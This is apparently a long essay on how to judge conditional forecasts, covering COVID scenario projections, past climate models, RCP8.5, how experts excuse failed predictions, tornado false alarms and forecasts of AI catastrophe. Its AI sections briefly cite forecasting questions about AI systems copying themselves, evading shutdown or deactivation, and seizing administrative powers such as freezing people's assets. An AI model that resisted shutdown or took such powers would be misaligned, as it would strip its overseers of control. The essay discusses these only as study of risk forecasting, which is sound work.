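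If the organisers specified beforehand how fast vaccine protection would fade, a wrong rate counts as an error in the conditions, but if they left the rate to the modellers, it counts as an error in the model. A forecaster who could decide this afterwards would be tempted to count every miss as a failed condition.

The evaluators' method is also imperfect, because the closest scenario may not be very close. If their choices were good and the models were well calibrated, the chosen scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, the Hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, as in the 900-admissions example. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the models under the conditions that occurred might be a better test.

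Their evaluation also doesn't test the projections' effect on policy. The Hub's work informed the decision to recommend new boosters to a wide range of ages in September 2022. Suppose the Hub had projected 1,000 deaths without boosters and 800 with them, and 800 people had then died. The second projection would have been correct, but nobody would know whether the boosters had saved 200 lives, because that depends on whether the first projection was also correct.

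### Old climate models

A projection of global warming depends on the physics of the climate and on how much greenhouse gas people emit. Climate scientists can reasonably expect to be judged on the physics, since they have no special ability to predict economic growth or energy policy. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001.

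They first compared the projected and observed rates of warming, generally up to 2017. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

They then adjusted for the conditions. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by changing the balance between the energy that it absorbs and the energy that it gives off. Scientists call this change forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues divided each model's projected warming by its projected increase in forcing, and did the same for the real world:

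implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. A model can pass this test even if its inputs included far too much carbon dioxide, as long as it warms by the right amount for the forcing it receives. For the real world, the evaluators used five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of how human activity had changed the forcing. After the adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

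In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues published warming projections for three scenarios, A, B and C, and called B "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics have cited the difference as evidence that climate models overestimate warming.

But forcing in Scenario B rose 27% faster than the average estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen's team had expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol restricted. Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by the forcing ratio of 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing. More of the error therefore came from the conditions than from the model.

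Part of the remaining 21% comes from how people measure temperature. The model's figure is for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which has warmed more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this makes modelled warming look about 7% higher, and correcting for it would reduce the 21% to about 13%. Given the uncertainty in the temperature and forcing records, they judged the projection consistent with observations even without that correction.

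Each projection also received a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. After the adjustment, Scenario B's score rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but some other projections' scores fell.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Too high | Consistent | 0.38 | 0.81 |
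| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Too high | Consistent | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Too low | Too high | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | Consistent | Too high | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | Too low | Too low | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Mitchell's projected temperature was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled. Like several models of the 1970s, his did not account for the time the oceans take to absorb heat, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low.

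The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. This makes the method more credible, because an adjustment that improved every projection would look like an excuse. It also means that the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections makes the models look somewhat better than they were. The adjustment adds uncertainty about past forcing, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counted as consistent, for instance, but its adjusted skill score could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

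Another limit is that the method works only if the assumed conditions are reasonably similar to the real ones. Scenarios A and B passed after the adjustment, but Scenario C, which came from the same model, failed. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. A planet keeps warming for some time after forcing stops rising, so dividing warming by forcing gives a misleading answer. Similarly, a flood model that works at 4.6 metres may fail at six if the river breaks through an embankment.

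One of the four evaluators worked at the NASA institute where Hansen's team built its model, so sceptics might want an independent check. They can attempt one because the evaluators published their code and data.

### RCP8.5

The best-known climate scenario is RCP8.5, named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described it in *RCP 8.5* as a world with a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. Carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100, and coal use rises fivefold.

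RCP8.5 was one of a small set of pathways for climate modellers to use. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) explains that the researchers behind the set wanted it to span nearly all the scenarios others had published. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it represented about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy. Published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so this doesn't mean that a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of turning out as bad as RCP8.5 or worse.

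Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable share of recent studies on climate impacts had focused on it, and that people often called it "business as usual". That phrase can state a condition, that governments adopt no climate policies, or a forecast, that things will turn out this way unless governments change course. Many scenarios with much lower emissions also assumed no climate policy, so the condition alone did not make RCP8.5 the likely result.

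Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scenario's developers had called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case" (quoted in Kummer 2015). In 2021, two prominent American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, were still defending the label as "100% accurate". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rejected it the following year, writing that such scenarios are useful for exploring severe risks but should not be presented as typical business-as-usual projections (quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*).

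The scenarios designed for the next generation of climate models no longer include emissions that high. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says such emissions "have become implausible" because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. President Trump responded that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

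If emissions stay below those in RCP8.5, the condition for its warming projections has not been met, and climate models may still be right about how much warming such emissions would cause. Anyone who presented RCP8.5 as the likely future was wrong about energy use, not the physics of the climate.

Researchers also disagree about whether people averted RCP8.5 or were never heading for it. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disputes Van Vuuren and colleagues' explanation, denying that cheaper renewables or climate policy made the scenario implausible. But he goes too far by treating "implausible" as if it meant "impossible". The better evidence for his side comes from a 2017 paper by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, who questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. Their objection is particularly valuable because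 they made it years before the designers dropped the scenario.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster think that RCP8.5 was never likely and that the world has also made real progress. They estimate this progress by comparing current policies, which would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with the average scenario without climate policy, which would lead to about 3.5°C. The difference suggests that policy and technology have prevented about 0.7°C of warming. Using RCP8.5 as the comparison would give 1.7°C, more than twice as much. A minister who compared the outcome of a lockdown with Report 9's projection for an epidemic in which nobody took precautions would similarly overestimate the lockdown's effect.

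They admit nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and the average of many published scenarios is only a rough guide. Some of those scenarios already allowed for cheaper clean energy, which would make 0.7°C an underestimate. But the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker had projected 3.5°C and 3.6°C before the Paris climate agreement, so an estimate near 3.5°C is at least reasonable.

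### The new climate scenarios

In the highest of the new set's seven scenarios, governments abandon existing climate policies and clean technology progresses more slowly. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that this leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6–4.9°C in the highest scenarios of the previous three IPCC assessment cycles. The medium scenario, in which current policies continue, reaches 2.9°C. That is slightly more than the preliminary 2.8°C and would reduce the estimated progress from 0.7°C to about 0.6°C.

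Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the highest scenario is not "business as usual" and that the medium one is not a "most likely" scenario, apparently to prevent another misunderstanding. They decline to assign probabilities because doing so requires judgements that many of their colleagues don't share. But they include only plausible scenarios, which they define as those whose likelihood is not negligible, and they call that judgement subjective.

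All seven scenarios also leave out any damage that climate change might do to society, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. This is sensible, but it complicates scoring. If severe warming shrank the world economy, emissions might fall below those in the highest scenario, and an evaluator would have to treat the difference as an error in the conditions.

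Very high temperatures are still possible even though RCP8.5 has been dropped, because the physical response to emissions is also uncertain. Hausfather, Peters and Forster give a range of 2.5–4.4°C of warming in 2100 for the preliminary version of the new highest scenario. They find about a 2% chance of 4°C or more even in the medium scenario. A city still has a reason to ask whether its flood defences could cope with 4°C, although it should no longer describe this as what will happen without new policies.

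### What an evaluator needs

To score a conditional projection, an evaluator must be able to measure its conditions. Vaccination rates and greenhouse gases can be measured fairly well, but compliance with social distancing could not be. The forecaster should also specify beforehand which quantities are conditions and which are part of her model.

The evaluator also needs a record of the model. Hausfather and colleagues could test papers from the 1970s because those papers included both the projected temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. An evaluator could also enter the restrictions that governments actually imposed into Report 9's model and rerun it. If an expert based her probability on intuition, there is no model to rerun. The evaluator can ask her what she would have predicted under the real conditions, but knowing what happened may influence her answer.

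Even with good records, a few cases may be too few to judge a forecaster by. Suppose a forecaster gives five independent 95% intervals and one misses. That is a miss rate of 20%, about the same as the Hub's, but a calibrated forecaster would have at least one miss in five about 23% of the time. If four out of 20 intervals miss, the rate is the same, but a calibrated forecaster would have at least four misses less than 2% of the time.

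The Hub made nearly 1.8 million projections, but they amount to far fewer independent tests, because a new variant that surprises the modellers in Ohio will probably surprise them in Michigan too. The climate evaluation has even less independent data, since all 17 projections concern the same planet over overlapping periods. That evaluation is persuasive mainly because scientists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and can check much of the physics separately.

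Some forecasts about AI could meet the first two requirements. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, includes enough measurable steps that people have begun grading it. A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to score, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare it with and nobody understands how one would happen nearly as well as scientists understand the greenhouse effect. An evaluator could score a forecaster on smaller, more frequent AI accidents, but would then need a reason to think that the forecaster's model also works for a far larger disaster.

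## How forecasters explain misses and how the public responds to false alarms

When a forecast fails, the forecaster must decide whether to change her mind, and her audience must decide whether to listen next time. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied both decisions, though mostly with political predictions and weather warnings.

### What political experts said when they were wrong

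The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics to forecast events and say how confident they were. In 1988, for example, he asked about the future of the Soviet Union. Once the outcomes were clear, he interviewed the experts again. Those who had been 80% confident were right only about half the time, and those who had been wrong tended to reinterpret events to fit what they already believed.

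*Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* describes how forecasters explained their misses at the end of the Cold War. Liberals had feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought that the West could contain it but that it would never change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet nearly everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

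Tetlock listed the defences experts gave for failed forecasts. One of the most common was that the predicted event had almost happened. Other experts said that the condition for their forecast had never held, that they were wrong only about the timing, or that they had made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been worse.

Tetlock reported in 1998 that some experts relied on the "almost happened" defence more than others. He used a questionnaire to measure their need for closure, meaning their dislike of ambiguity and preference for simple, settled explanations. High scorers were especially willing to say that history had nearly gone another way when this protected one of their own conditional forecasts, but especially unwilling when it would undermine their account of the past.

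This double standard is more damning than any single defence. Anyone who gives a forecaster credit for misses that almost came true should also deduct successes that almost failed. Suppose an expert gets five out of ten forecasts right, but feels she deserves a score of eight because three of her misses almost came true. If three of her successes almost failed, the same rule brings her score back to five.

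### Telling a good defence from an excuse

All these defences can be true, just as the hydrologist's forecast could be sound even if the high street stayed dry. In an interview for Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well*, the psychologist Don Moore warns against "resulting", a poker term for judging a decision only by how it turned out. A critic who refuses to consider any defence of a failed forecast makes this mistake.

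A forecaster who claims that something almost happened needs a measure of how close it came. In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected independence by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly say she was nearly right. Someone who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power could point to the hardliners who tried to seize control in August 1991, but that defence is weaker because there was no vote count to settle how close the coup came to succeeding.

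An expert who says that her condition never held should be able to point to what she wrote at the time. For example, she might forecast riots if a government introduces "rapid" market reforms. The government then sells half its factories in a year, and nobody riots. If she now says that the reforms were too slow to count, a reviewer can check whether she called them rapid while she still expected riots. The reviewer can also ask whether she would have claimed success if riots had broken out, since that would mean she thought the condition was met.

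The defence that a forecast was right but early is more believable when the forecast's earlier steps have already happened. A forecaster who predicted that a ruling party would lose power within five years may well be right but early if, by the fifth year, the party has lost its majority and governs only with a rival's support. She probably isn't if it has just won a landslide. Either way, the delay should make her somewhat less confident.

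The "right mistake" defence justifies the decision to warn rather than explaining why the event didn't happen. An adviser who overestimated an enemy's strength may say that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. She could be right, but it is then fair to ask whether she believed her estimate or gave it to make people careful.

If the hydrologist raised the number on purpose, she may have led the council to count the severity of a flood twice. Suppose she believes the flood risk is 1%, too low to justify the sandbags in the earlier example, but announces 10% because a flood is much worse than wasted sandbags. The council then multiplies 10% by the loss from a flood, which already reflects how bad a flood is, and buys the sandbags. She should have reported 1% and argued separately that the council had underestimated the loss.

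Forecasters can also blame bad luck, and only a long record can disprove that. If experts are right about half the time when they claim 80% confidence, they will miss about 50 of 100 such forecasts, but bad luck should explain only about 20 of those misses. Most of the people who blame bad luck must be mistaken, even if nobody can tell which ones. But many of Tetlock's experts were forecasting the same events, so one surprise like Gorbachev could make a lot of them wrong.

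### "When Prophecy Fails"

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the believers became more committed and began seeking converts. People still cite it as evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief.

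*When Prophecy Fails* is probably not good evidence that believers seek more converts after a prophecy fails. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date, that its leader, Martin, recanted, and that her followers soon gave up their beliefs. He also accuses the researchers of fabricating psychic messages and manipulating the group, in which one of them, Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority. Researchers who later studied other groups with failed prophecies, including Pentecostals and a Baha'i sect, generally did not find the effect either. Kelly adds that groups that survived a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that fell apart, which makes survival look more common than it is.

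Ryan Whalen notes in The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older research. Even so, Martin's group is a poor basis for predicting how people who warn about AI will behave if their forecasts fail. Tetlock's experts are a better guide, and they mostly kept their views and found reasons for doing so when their forecasts failed.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

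Residents of Carnation, Washington, seem to have stopped responding to the town's evacuation alarm after repeated false alarms. Each time it went off, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and waited for residents, but "nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus for *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's tendency to take warnings less seriously after false alarms. Tornado warnings are the best place to look for it because so many are false. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that standard, about three in four of its warnings are false alarms, a share called the false alarm ratio. Even so, a one in four chance of a tornado nearby is a good reason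 to spend half an hour in the basement.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, looked for the effect in a laboratory experiment with 354 participants. On each of a series of imaginary winter nights, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, then decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them untreated. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers regarded the results as the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and considered the effect moderate.

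Other researchers have cited the same experiment as evidence that there is no such effect, because lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. The two readings are compatible if only large differences in the rate matter. In that case, cutting false alarms from, say, 75% to 70% would do little to increase compliance.

The experiment also suggested that warnings work better if they include a probability. This makes sense, because people who are told only to salt the roads will think the advice was wrong if the morning is mild. Adding that there is a 30% chance of ice tells them to expect many mild mornings.

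### Tornado deaths and tornado shelters

Participants in an experiment about salting roads face no real danger, so it is important to check what happens outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to allow for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

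This large effect creates a dilemma for forecasters. If they warn more readily, they miss fewer tornadoes and give people more time, but they also issue more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that the opposing effects on casualties were about equal, which suggests that the weather service couldn't save lives by warning either more or less readily.

But they counted casualties and did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the model didn't capture, such as how sturdy their houses are. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated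 that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. For example, if 60% of people would have acted in one county, about 55% would have acted in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

Residents seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%, but 65% of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never". Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the real ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and this perception did not predict what people did. Perhaps people learn from experience to ignore a siren without forming an opinion about how often it is wrong, unlike the villagers in the fable, who stop coming because they remember the earlier alarms. Or something else about those counties may explain the result. Only 11% of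 the sampled numbers yielded an interview, so the people who answered may also be unusual.

The largest of these surveys found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in summer 2016. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they had acted on a tornado warning. The odds of acting were about 6% higher in one pair of surveys and 3% higher in the other when the ratio was ten points higher, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

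Chance alone probably can't explain the conflict, because these estimates are too precise to be consistent with an 18% fall. But Trainor's team asked about a particular warning within about a month, while Lim's participants may have been recalling events from much longer ago. The false alarm ratio also averaged almost 90% in the southeastern counties, and about 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. If people lose trust as the ratio rises from 50% to 80% and then have little trust left to lose, a survey of those counties would miss most of the effect.

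Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. This contradicts both the fable and an earlier study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously. If so, their belief that false alarms are common isn't what makes them act.

Participants also reported feeling much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. However, 44% said it would make them more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. These answers are encouraging, but people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, and looking for more information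 can take up most of the time available to shelter.

Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms did little damage. But a study by Ripberger and colleagues linked false alarms to lower trust in the weather service and weaker intentions to respond to warnings. It found that missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so a forecaster can't protect her reputation just by withholding warnings. False alarms probably reduce people's response in some circumstances, but the effect is less certain than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and people don't usually stop listening altogether.

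### From tornadoes to AI

The tests for a good defence aren't specific to politics. They apply equally to someone whose forecast of an AI disaster has failed and to someone who predicted that AI progress would stall by a certain year and now says that it almost did. But Tetlock had a major advantage because he had recorded what his experts predicted and how confident they were. Without such a record, a forecaster who was 90% sure can later remember being only concerned.

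The false alarm studies are a less reliable guide for AI. Families respond to a tornado warning by taking shelter, and within an hour they know whether they needed to. Responding to a warning about AI usually requires a government or a company to do something expensive, and people may never all agree that the danger has passed. They may not be relieved to avoid a disaster that never felt close, so they might not feel the gratitude that southeastern residents reported.

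People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of this second group suspected lying. Conditional warnings about AI allow even more disagreement, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm can look false afterward (the preparedness paradox). The weather service has no regular way to tell the public that a warning was false or why. People who warn about AI could easily publish such explanations, though whether this would preserve trust is unknown.

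There seems to be no comparable study of whether failed warnings about AI make people ignore later ones. It is also unclear whether one person's failed forecast damages the credibility of others who gave more careful warnings. Tornado researchers have had less reason to study this, because official tornado warnings in the United States come from a single agency, whereas anyone can issue a warning about AI. The surveys also covered households rather than ministers, who may respond quite differently after paying for preparations they didn't need.

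Researchers could test some of this with a version of the road-salting experiment. Participants would play a regulator who receives a series of warnings about new AI systems, some from a source that states probabilities and some from one that only recommends a delay. They would lose points for both needless delays and accidents. This would show whether stating probabilities helps a source keep people's trust when it raises many false alarms. The experiment would be less informative about catastrophes, because participants can learn what a 30% warning means in a few dozen rounds but would need hundreds to learn much about a 1% warning, which is more than real regulators will get.

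## What expert forecasts of AI catastrophe can and cannot be tested on

A participant in that experiment would learn within minutes whether each warning was right. Someone who says in 2026 that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 could wait 74 years and still not know whether 20% was a sensible figure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback arrives too slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the distant one.

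The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for near-term events that would change forecasts of AI catastrophe. Its researchers ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, and then how much their estimate would change if, say, AI systems became able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down before 2030. If learning whether a few such events had happened would change the estimate a lot, people could test the long-run forecast indirectly.

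### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

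| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Years without a catastrophe will barely help anyone choose between these groups. An observer who gives each group a 50% chance of being right about the risk of mass death should lower the experts' chance only to 49.9% if no mass death has occurred by 2030, and to 48.9% if none has occurred by 2050.

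*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Because nobody could yet score the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. That would favour the low estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters scored higher simply because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

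After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, six times with it, and a little over twice with both the assumption and the later deadline. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about timing, though the comparison is rough because the original question covered only extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up covered extinction from any cause.

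### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with the outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
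| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four measures, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, an observer could multiply these ratios and conclude that the evidence favoured the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably caused all four results, and if the results are counted as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

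The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts were also less accurate on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Specialists may simply expect more from technology than generalists do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

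The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found that every correlation was close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore supports neither the optimists nor the pessimists, who might have hoped the Olympiad result would help their case.

The 38 questions are also a weak test, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on those by assuming that little will change, but that assumption does not help predict whether something unprecedented will happen by 2100.

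### How much an answer would matter

A better test would use questions chosen because their answers bear on the catastrophe. To find them, the institute's researchers use a measure called the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her probability for another. (Economists use the same phrase for how much an answer would improve a decision, which can be quite different.)

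Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers have to fit together:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

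Alice can't expect the answer to raise her estimate on average, or she should have raised it already. She can expect it to change. The size of a change from an old probability p to a new probability q is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This comes to 0.0184 for the rise to 28% and 0.0061 for the fall to 15.7%. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information:

0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0104

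To interpret that number, Alice has to compare it with the value of the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. By the same formula, a certain answer to that question would be worth 0.5004. The question about self-copying AI is worth about 2.1% as much to her, even though a "yes" would raise her estimate by eight percentage points.

An event that would alarm a forecaster can also have almost no value by this measure. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But they put the chance of this at only about 0.2%, so they expected to learn very little from finding out whether it happened.

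In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used the measure to compare ways of choosing questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how much an event would raise or lower the chance of extinction.

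The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

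This is a low standard, because the sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The best of the popular questions had 0.28% of the value of a crystal ball. The best question from the interviews, with 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The next best, with 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take over certain administrative powers by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

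The most informative event on the list is itself a disaster, so a government that waited for it before judging the risk of extinction would act too late to prevent many deaths. The scores also come from eight people making very quick judgements, some in a minute or less. Every expert in the study was highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two groups valued different questions because of their training or because of their views on the risk.

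### The search for a deciding question

Rosenberg and colleagues had the harder aim of finding questions that would bring people who disagreed closer together. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the group medians do not represent expert opinion in general.

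The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stays tiny for at least a million years. Nobody will be able to confirm in 2100 that a collapse will last that long. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the way politicians and the public had responded to AI, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

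The deadlock doesn't seem to be due to a failure to listen. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Members of each group could summarise the other group's arguments well but still did not believe them.

An ideal question for resolving a dispute about AI risk is one whose answer would bring the two sides' forecasts together. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but they agree that it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so once they know whether it happened, they will nearly agree about the risk.

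The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. None came close to the ideal. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the sceptic and the concerned participant who were in the middle when they ranked all 121 possible pairs:

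| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22%. When the two possible answers are weighted by that probability, the average gap between the participants' forecasts is about one percentage point smaller after the answer is known than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

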